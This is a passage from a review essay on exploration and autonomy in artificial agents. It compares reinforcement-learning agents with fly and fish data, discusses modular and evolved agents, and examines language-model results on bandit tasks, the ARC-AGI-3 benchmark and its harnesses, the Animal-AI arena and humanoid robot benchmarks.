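| γ-Progress (learning progress) | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| MAX (disagreement among models) | 4 | 18,486 | 50.0% | 92.2% |
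| ICM (prediction error) | 0 | 14,997 | – | – |
| RND (novelty) | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as well as movement did in both the flies and DIAYN, although DIAYN's turns were easier to predict. NGU came close to the flies' 66.5%, but its internal activity did not improve on predictions from its movement, and it made only 197 turns. MAX's score of 92.2% means little because it depends on four left turns.

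DIAYN also reproduced the differences between individual flies. One fly turned left 140 times and right twice, whereas another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. The nine DIAYN runs, each with a different skill, varied about as much. Some other methods came close to the flies' average preference for one side, but their runs varied little. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly has one fairly fixed way of exploring, and that the variety among flies helps the population cover more ground.

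The same differences make the turn predictions hard to interpret. Kutscher and colleagues pooled the turns of all nine flies, so a classifier could score above chance by identifying the fly. By their counts, always guessing each fly's usual direction would get 33% of left turns and 90% of right turns correct, or 61% on average, compared with 66.5% from brain activity. A classifier could recognise DIAYN's skills in the same way, since each run kept one skill for 30 minutes. The agent's raw sense of its own posture and movement alone predicted 79.1% of its turns, and the network's internal activity added only three percentage points. The predictions are therefore better evidence of lasting habits than of plans for particular turns. Brezovec and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance to how each fly was mounted on the ball, so some of these habits may not be the flies' own.

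### What a match with an animal can show

Neither agent learned from recordings of an animal's brain or was rewarded for imitating an animal, so a good match is evidence that the reward is enough to produce the behaviour in that body and setting. The comparisons can also rule out candidate rewards. For example, a reward that makes an agent spin to the right for four and a half hours is a poor explanation of a fly's wandering, at least in the version the researchers tested. Another version might do better, because they trained the simulated fly only once with each method, used the same settings throughout, and altered several methods from their original form.

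A match in behaviour cannot show that the animal computes the same reward, because a different reward, or a rule with no reward, could produce the same behaviour. The two projects also settled on different rewards. Kutscher and colleagues tried 20 methods on the fly, but not 3M-Progress, and Keller and colleagues did not try DIAYN on the fish. These experiments have not yet shown that one intrinsic reward can account for both animals.

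The comparisons are even weaker evidence of flexible autonomy. The virtual fly's weights were frozen during the test, so it could not retain anything it learned, although its network did carry a short-term memory from one moment to the next. The virtual fish needed up to ten million steps of training in the open-loop setting before it gave up and tried again as a real fish does. The comparison is only partly fair, because the real fish has already been shaped by evolution and its own earlier swimming. But if the training stands in for that history, the test doesn't show the agent adapting to something new.

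The range of behaviour is also small. The virtual fish swims or rests, and the virtual fly never feeds, courts or flies. The designers chose the seven primitives and took the leg movements from real flies, so realistic walking is not evidence for any of the rewards, but the order and timing of the choices can be. The computer drew the fly's skill at random and kept it for the whole run, so the fly did not choose it. In Keller's definition, an autonomous agent switches between internal states as conditions change. The virtual fish comes closer to this than the virtual fly, although it has fewer behaviours.

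### One module for each need

Neither virtual animal had to eat or drink. An earlier line of work gave agents several needs at once but did not compare the agents with recordings from animals. Keramati and Gutkin's theory combines all of an agent's shortages into one drive. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent does better if it keeps its needs separate until it has to act.

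The agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It could see the squares next to it and sense its four internal levels. The levels started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 each step. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps and had to learn while its levels were falling.

One version had a single network trained on the combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, or modules, with about 1.1 million adjustable numbers in total, the same as the single network. Every module received the same information, but its reward depended on only one of the four levels. Each module estimated how good every possible move would be for its own need. The agent added up the estimates for each move and took the move with the highest total. For example, considering only two modules, if the food module rates a step left at 3 and a step right at 1,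 and the water module rates them at 0 and 2.5, the agent goes right, because right totals 3.5 and left totals 3.

The single network did better with a longer initial period of random moves, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with only 1% of its moves random from the outset. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another. When the water module controls the agent's movement, the food module learns about places it would not have led the agent to. This reduces the need for curiosity, but it is not quite exploration, because the agent, like the bacterium, gathers information on trips it makes for other reasons.

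Halfway through some of the lives, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value the agent had never encountered. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, whereas the modular agent kept them steady. Unlike the frozen fly, both versions were still learning, so this tested how well they coped with change within one life. The researchers tuned the discount factor for the single network and then gave the modular agent the same one, which made the comparison fair to the single network.

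A follow-up by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reported the same advantages in various simulated environments. The modular agents also coped better than single networks as the number of needs grew. The group attributes this partly to the exploration that comes from having several modules and partly to a more efficient representation of the world.

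*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites these results in support of keeping several objectives separate. It also concedes that having several drives does not by itself disprove the idea that one reward is enough, since a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number. The experiments show that separate needs can make learning easier and more robust, but they do not show that a single reward cannot express the same goals.

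The 2022 experiment also left out several things that make a mouse's needs hard to balance. All four needs had the same set point and fell at the same rate, so none was more urgent than the others. The discount factor was 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of its value and the agents hardly looked ahead. There were also no predators to interrupt them.

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) includes a test that combines navigation with a predator. The controller has separate parts for tracking heading, for memory, for generating commands and for proposing local movements. It did best on average in tests that repeated the training three and six times. It also learned to hand control decisively to one part at a time, but this does not guarantee that it switches at the right moment.

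### Migrations without a reward

The designers wrote the reward in all these experiments, but *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) uses none. Its agents live on a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares and need water, energy and biomass, a material found in every body and needed to produce offspring. An agent that runs short of something essential soon loses health and dies. One that has collected enough can reproduce. Its offspring inherits a copy of its neural network with small random changes, and that network then stays fixed for life.

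In the simulated world called Beach, water lies on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that could sense only their own state and the square they stood on occasionally wandered onto land and often died there because they failed to find the way back. In one run, these deaths nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land within 50,000 steps. As the biomass in the water declined, the population shrank, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

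The researchers then gave agents a compass. The population at first shrank in the same way, but after about 150,000 steps some agents began to travel inland to collect the biomass and return to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population stayed fairly stable until the run ended at two million steps. The agents received no reward for these journeys, but those that made them had access to more food and left more offspring.

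The compass and the size of the world both mattered. In the largest world, such journeys appeared in all four runs with a compass and in one of the four without it. On a 256 by 256 grid, none of the four populations with a compass died out, but all four without it did. On the smaller grids, even populations with a compass were less stable. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, where the team works, project leader Aaron Walsman explains that an early accident is less likely to wipe out a large population, so useful behaviour has more time to spread.

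These agents balance needs that pull them in opposite directions, since an agent that stays inland too long runs out of water. The designers decided how much each action uses up and how much an agent can carry, but they did not set the value of food relative to water, whereas the can-collecting robot's reward fixed this kind of trade-off. The journeys may need only a simple rule, such as walking inland when well supplied with water and back when short of it. The agents have no memory, so each choice depends only on what they sense at that moment. Results from other landscapes also fit a simple rule. On an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water, all four runs produced the journeys and none ended in extinction. Around a lake, where no such rule works, two of the four populations died out.

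In a separate experiment, agents that could see a small area around them moved less and ate more than agents that could not. They also attacked other agents less often, and about 75% of their attacks were successful. These results show better foraging and hunting, but not that any agent sought information for its own sake. No individual adapted through experience, because only the population changed.

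A system without a reward can also still have a selection criterion. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes this point about a similar experiment, in which a simulated bacterium has a controller of only 20 adjustable numbers. A controller lasts longer when its body is near food, and when it expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. No controller receives a score, but survival acts as one at the level of the population. Shkolnikov expected the surviving controllers to learn to steer by their sensors. In the first version of the experiment, they instead pushed steadily backwards, which happened to hold the body just inside the feeding area, although a steering controller that Shkolnikov built by hand did better. In another version, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors partway through. A frozen controller then steered away from the food, while a population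 that was still evolving acquired a new way to reach it.

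## Tests of exploration in games without instructions

The simulated animals lived in worlds their designers had chosen, and most trained or evolved there for a long time. To test whether a general-purpose AI model explores, researchers put it in an unfamiliar environment and record what it tries.

### Language models at the slot machines

The simplest test of this kind is a bandit problem described in words. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 about a set of buttons with unknown average payouts. Before each press, the model read a record of the earlier presses and their results. Most setups did not produce reliable exploration. In many runs, after some early bad luck with the best button, the model never tried it again, as a greedy agent would. The only setup that worked well used GPT-4, asked it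 to reason step by step, and replaced the raw record with each button's press count and average payout.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that models were often poor at picking the best option from past results, but good at suggesting what to try when there were very many options with meaningful descriptions. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, did better.

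A model has less need to explore if it already knows that fire and water make steam. In a bandit problem, it also knows what the buttons do and that the aim is a high payout. A harder test would take away both kinds of knowledge.

### 135 games and no rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, on 25 March 2026. The foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". There are 135 games, according to its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anyone can play 25 of them, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private for testing. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics.

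Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and relied only on ideas that people grasp early in life, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to work that out from how the coloured shapes behave.

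Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial. A level ends when the player reaches a state the designers chose as a win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers ran a million random steps on each game to check that luck alone would not get a player past the later levels.

The model's standard instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They do not define winning. The model has to explore by pressing keys to see what they do, and every press counts against its score.

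### How the score works

The foundation compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes:

score for a level = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Only actions that affect the game count. The model can think for as long as it likes between them. For a level that takes a person 10 actions:

| Model's actions | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |
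| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 115% (the maximum) |

Squaring the ratio penalises a model that tries everything until something works. In official tests, the foundation saves money by stopping a model after five times the human median number of actions, so the model that needs 100 actions would have to stop at 50 and score nothing.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. A model's score on a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it has completed. A model that finishes three levels in as many actions as a person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. The overall score is the average over all games.

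The foundation got its human figures by testing 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once and without practice, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's performance. The foundation soon replaced this with the median of the players who had completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early choice that nobody could have known to be wrong put the lowest number of actions out of reach.

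The foundation's 100% human score is a standard it built from successful players, and a typical person would fall short of it. A forum commenter, momom2, compares the method to "p-hacking", arguing that its rules guarantee a high human score and punish anything slightly below it. The foundation's own figures for the 25 public games partly support this criticism. People finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

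But this does not explain the low scores of early models, because a model that finished only the tutorial in a five-level game, at human speed, would already score 6.7% for that game.

### March 2026: scores below 1%

No frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported scores of 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for xAI's Grok-4.20. Under the revised scoring, Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%.

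A simpler program had done better on a small preview of the benchmark in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. Tufa Labs, a research company, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and its agent favoured those actions. This is a crude form of exploration, since the agent treated any change as useful and relied on chance to win.

Before the launch, the foundation also tested harnesses that researchers had built by hand for these games. One, from Duke University, let a model write and run Python code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded from the tr87 result that models could read the grids and use the controls. It also concluded that hand-built harnesses were a poor way to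 measure general ability, because their benefits did not carry over from game to game.

The researchers had built their harnesses with three other games, so tr87 and bp35 were both unfamiliar. The Decoder therefore oversimplifies when it describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. The two games also differ in difficulty, since half of the human players finished tr87 but only one in seven finished bp35. The harness helped a lot in some unfamiliar games and not at all in others. On this evidence, Opus 4.6 lacked some ability that the harness could only sometimes make up for.

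### What a model remembers between moves

Scores stayed low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which allowed it to explore and plan more independently.

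According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on a set of puzzle games surprised the company because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI suspected that the test was holding the model back, and the ARC Prize Foundation's harness turned out to be part of the cause.

Before each move, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately, often at length. It might notice that the up key moves a block two cells, guess that the block belongs inside a yellow frame, and plan six moves to get it there. It then sends one action. The official harness deleted the private reasoning after every action. On the next turn, the model could see its earlier moves and its brief visible replies, but not the observations and plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

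The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, according to a Chinese report on OpenAI's findings, IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). In a long game, the model therefore lost the record of its first experiments, which had often taught it what the keys did.

OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of the game cd82 with OpenAI's harness, while no frontier model had got past the first level with the official one.

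The model's weights were the same in both cases. The harness let the model use what it had already discovered by exploring, but did not teach it how to explore. Similarly, Krishnamurthy and colleagues had found that GPT-4 played bandit games fairly well when given a tally of past results.

Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet still ruled out harnesses that someone had made for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. The foundation now reports two scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes them by what carries over between moves:

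- The Standard harness keeps the notes that the model chooses to write in its visible replies. It is the same for every company's models.
- The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning as well, and compacts long conversations. It uses the features that each company offers for its own models.

### GPT-6 Astra passes the human baseline

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on the 55 private games that the foundation uses for commercial models, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

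| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning had almost no effect on scores with the Provider Adapter but a large effect with the Standard harness, presumably because a model without access to its earlier reasoning has to repeat it. Astra scored higher with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. The adapter was also cheaper, at $18,817 for the run that scored 99.9%, compared with $26,098 for the Standard run that scored 62.7%.

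OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the model's higher score, 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the two came from different harnesses. The objection is right, but the best OpenAI score with the Standard harness still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months.

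With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models that worked out the rules generally then played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It used a compact code of its own to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. In one game, the notes gave the coordinates of each control and the order in which to lengthen and shorten a set of coloured mechanisms. In a separate test, Astra could write and run programs. For the maze with guards, it first built a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions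 against what it saw, so it could tell when its understanding of the game was wrong.

The comparison with people leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra needed less experience of each game than a person does, but it was not cheaper. It cost about $340 per game ($18,817 for 55 games), whereas the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Another difference is that the human players could not write programs or notes.

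### The results of December 2026

On 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 with a perfect 100%. On 4 December the foundation announced the results of its annual competition, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores with both harnesses:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
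| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The foundation's list gives 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model, without naming the harness. It must be the adapter, since the model scores 81.2% with the Standard harness. Fable 5.2 leads when models have to choose what to write down, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads when the harness keeps everything. Deciding what to remember is therefore a separate skill from working out a game, and the Standard harness tests both.

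Tufa Labs won the competition for open-source entries with 72.56%. The runner-up, the Fields Model Initiative, reports in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* that 4,923 teams took part and that it finished 1.4 points behind. Entries had to run without an internet connection, so they could not use the large commercial models.

Tufa Labs had also won an interim prize in June with an agent called The Duck. According to ARC Prize's description, The Duck used a small open model, Qwen 3.6, which played by writing and running Python code. Like the foundation's original harness, it deleted its oldest messages to make room for new ones, but it also stored the state of the game in Python variables, which can remain after the messages are deleted. The team found that adding hand-designed tools made the agent worse, and that a better underlying model and seeing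 the board as an image helped most.

The winning score is not directly comparable with Astra's, because the competition used the other 55 private games and the teams built their agents for this benchmark, which the foundation does not allow on its official leaderboard. The score still suggests that playing unfamiliar games of this kind no longer requires a frontier model.

### Exploration, and whose goal it serves

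At launch, the foundation presented ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of the gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt" in unfamiliar situations. Leading models closed that gap on this test within about six months. These results are evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot explore an unfamiliar environment without being told its rules.

Sceptics can reply that the models learned the type of game instead of learning to explore. A player who has seen thousands of puzzles may guess the rules at once and have little to explore. The foundation believes that developers trained their models, by accident or design, on tasks resembling its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those benchmarks' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the codes.

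Opus 5's results provide some evidence for this objection. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 improved far less on it than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games but doesn't prove that such training took place. However, ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from the public ones to make such training less useful, and Ning's result concerns a model that scored 30%, not the later ones that scored close to 100%. Testing those later models on a private set from another designer would settle the matter.

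The benchmark is weaker evidence about goals. The technical paper counts goal-setting among the abilities it measures, and defines it as picking out desirable future states without explicit instructions. But a model in these games does not choose its own goal. It is instructed to win, and has to discover what the designers count as winning. This skill is useful for an assistant whose user gives vague instructions. It is still an unusually demanding form of task performance, and the model explores in order to complete the task, as a coding agent adds print statements to find a bug.

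The foundation also says that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. Each of those properties makes exploration easier. In a deterministic game, a key that moves a block once will always do so in the same situation, so one press can be enough to learn what it does there, whereas one pull of a slot machine reveals very little about its odds. A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not show that a model would play a bandit problem well. The games also contain nothing like the screen of random dots that traps agents seeking prediction error.

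Each game has an end, so there is always something for a model to find, whereas a worm that passes up a thin patch of bacteria has no assurance that a richer one exists. The game also does not advance until the model moves, so the model can take as long as it needs to choose, while hunger or a predator may force an animal to act sooner.

The results also don't show how long the learning lasts, since a model carries its discoveries from level to level but not for days. Success in these games has not yet extended to open-ended research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own staff. The foundation is now building ARC-AGI-4 around tasks that require new ideas, and hopes to launch it in early 2027.

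## Animal test batteries, robots and the embodied Turing test

An agent can play ARC-AGI-3 without a body, and the game changes only when the agent acts. Animals explore and meet their needs by moving through a world that keeps changing while they decide what to do. Several research groups have designed tests of whether machines can do the same.

### An artificial beaver

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), a paper by 27 researchers from neuroscience and AI, proposes an embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. The test differs by species, so an artificial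 beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

Zador and colleagues suggest working up through the animals that neuroscientists know best: worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. Almost all animals move towards food and away from threats. More complex animals have further skills, such as combining sight with smell, finding the way back to a place and weighing a reward against a danger. An engineer could therefore reuse what worked for the worm when building an artificial fly. They expect that adapting a faithful copy of one species to another may be straightforward. There is some reason for doubt, because the intrinsic reward that worked best for the virtual fish was different from the one that worked best for the virtual fly.

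Researchers would score an artificial animal by comparing it with recordings of real ones. For some species, these recordings now cover much of the ethogram, the full catalogue of the species' behaviour. A group could concentrate on movement, social behaviour, or memory over short periods or a lifetime, and shared tasks would let it compare results with other groups. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no AI system was close to passing the embodied Turing test. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) counts two projects with a virtual rat as steps towards the test. In one, a rat trained by reinforcement learning showed a rich range of behaviour.

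The word "indistinguishable" leaves open who makes the comparison, how long it lasts and how small a difference may be ignored. *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a test for robots in which a person interacts with a robot for one minute and then says whether it was running itself or someone was operating it remotely. The robot passes if the person takes it for a remote-controlled one. One minute is enough to judge a reaction but too short to observe a mouse's hunger, which builds up over hours. Human judges are also easy to fool. Zador and colleagues themselves say that the success of language models in conversation partly reflects how readily people credit a machine with agency.

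*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) replaces the judge with a measurement. A model passes if its behaviour and internal activity differ from an animal's no more than one animal's differ from another's. This threshold is clear but lenient where individuals vary a lot. The flies that Brezovec and colleagues recorded differed so much in which way they turned that an artificial fly could strongly prefer either side and still pass.

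An artificial animal could also pass by imitation. A network trained to reproduce recordings of a hungry rat might behave like one without having anything that works as hunger. To detect this, researchers would have to create situations that the recordings don't contain, for example by moving the food or blocking the usual path, and compare how the real and artificial animals respond. Failing the test is also weak evidence that a machine can't explore, learn and balance its needs, because it could do all of these well without moving like the animal it is modelled on.

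Zador and colleagues, like Moravec, regard animal skills as the harder part of reaching human-level intelligence, and they expect the remaining step to be fairly small. AI has since developed in a different order, and models that outplay untrained people at ARC-AGI-3 still cannot reliably put a dish in a dishwasher. AI has solved abstract puzzles without animal-level skills, though flexible autonomy may still require them.

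### Animal psychology in a 3D arena

Researchers can guard against imitation by keeping the test situations secret. The organisers of the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, a competition based on experiments from animal psychology, did this. In the set-up that Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) describe in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, the player is a ball that rolls around a walled 3D arena and sees only what is in front of it. Yellow fruit is worth points, green fruit is worth points and ends the round, and red fruit or a red patch of floor ends it in failure. The player loses points as time passes. Developers received the arena and its objects for training, but none of the 300 test tasks.

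One group of tasks concerns hidden objects. The arena holds the player still while a green fruit drops behind a wall, then releases the player, which has to go to the fruit it can no longer see. Psychologists have run versions of this experiment with infants, several species of primate and four species of parrot. Another task copies the "trap tube", which psychologists use to study whether an animal understands cause and effect. To reach a fruit, the player has to push the block on the left, because pushing the one on the right knocks the fruit into the deadly zone. Other tasks require detours around walls, some of them transparent, or involve food inside a cylinder.

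Voudouris and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from the competition, most of which had learned by reinforcement learning. The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the programs 34%, with the best program reaching 49%. The programs did about as well as the children on the two easiest levels, which involved fetching visible food and choosing between rewards, and did worse on the other eight. Both groups did badly on tasks that required tools, though at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks.

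The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for their reaction times, and years of experience with real objects, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The programs' mistakes are more informative. Their scores on a simple walk to some food changed sharply when the researchers altered the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling, which a program that had learned to find food in general would have ignored. The competition's overall winner also had help from its developers, who had rewarded it for moving upwards so that it would seek out ramps.

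More recent algorithms have done better on some simpler tasks. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) gave the player a health level that falls steadily and rises when the player eats. In one foraging task, a tree drops ten fruits and the player has to collect them all before its health runs out. After a million training steps, Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns a model of its world and plans with it, did about as well as a short hand-written rule that heads for any fruit in view. Dreamer-v3 can therefore learn to forage, but a player doesn't need flexibility to do well on this task.

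In a second task, food appears only after the player presses a button, as in the chambers where psychologists train rats to press a lever. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to press the button in two million steps, but Dreamer-v3 did. Dreamer-v3 improved further when the researchers first placed it right in front of the button, where it was likely to press it by accident, and then moved its starting point further away in stages. Animal trainers use the same technique, called shaping, which reduces how much the learner has to explore on its own.

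Mecattaf and colleagues have also used the arena to test language models that can process images. Their study predates February 2025, so it cannot show how the models of late 2026 would do. Testing newer models on unpublished arena tasks would be a useful check on the ARC-AGI-3 results, because the arena adds moving objects and time pressure.

### Language models in control of a humanoid

A newer benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, tests whether language models can operate a robot. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, published it on 25 November 2026. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The model writes and runs code to move the robot, while a separate controller keeps it balanced.

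There are ten tasks, including playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, making a winning chess move, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee filter and loading a washing machine. For each task, the model gets five practice runs in five different scenes. It keeps only the files it has written, such as notes and code. It then faces ten new scenes with a different room, layout, lighting and details, and starts each one with a fresh copy of its files. Full success in a scene earns 100 points and partial progress earns fewer. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, lists the average scores of all nine models:

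| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded fully in 61 of its 100 scenes and averaged about 26 points of partial credit in the other 39. It got a perfect score on the piano, the abacus and an assembly task at a conveyor belt. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing the packages in the way. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack.

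Grasping caused much of the trouble. According to Laurente-Ticong, in every successful attempt to shelve the box, the robot squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In an extra test with a dish the models knew was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

These failures may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which tracks results across many robot benchmarks, ranked language models first and second in November, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

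### Clumsy hands and autonomy

Worms and flies show flexible autonomy without hands, so it cannot depend on grasping. The laundry score therefore measures task performance. Mu and colleagues saw paralysed zebrafish give up and try again, so researchers can study such decisions in animals that cannot move.

Physical skill does not imply autonomy, either. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges that he expected to take years, and a robot from the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Holson, not the robot, had chosen the chores. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Astra excelled at tasks that take some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles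 to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths, so Astra's top ranking depended on the mix of tasks.

Some of what looks like clumsiness comes from the harness. In a Robocurve experiment reported by Laurente-Ticong, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. Researchers can also supply ready-made motor skills. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Astra a library of skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, along with a lasting memory of where it had seen things. Controlling a real G1 robot in a kitchen it had never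 seen, Astra gathered the coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start, each at a person's request.

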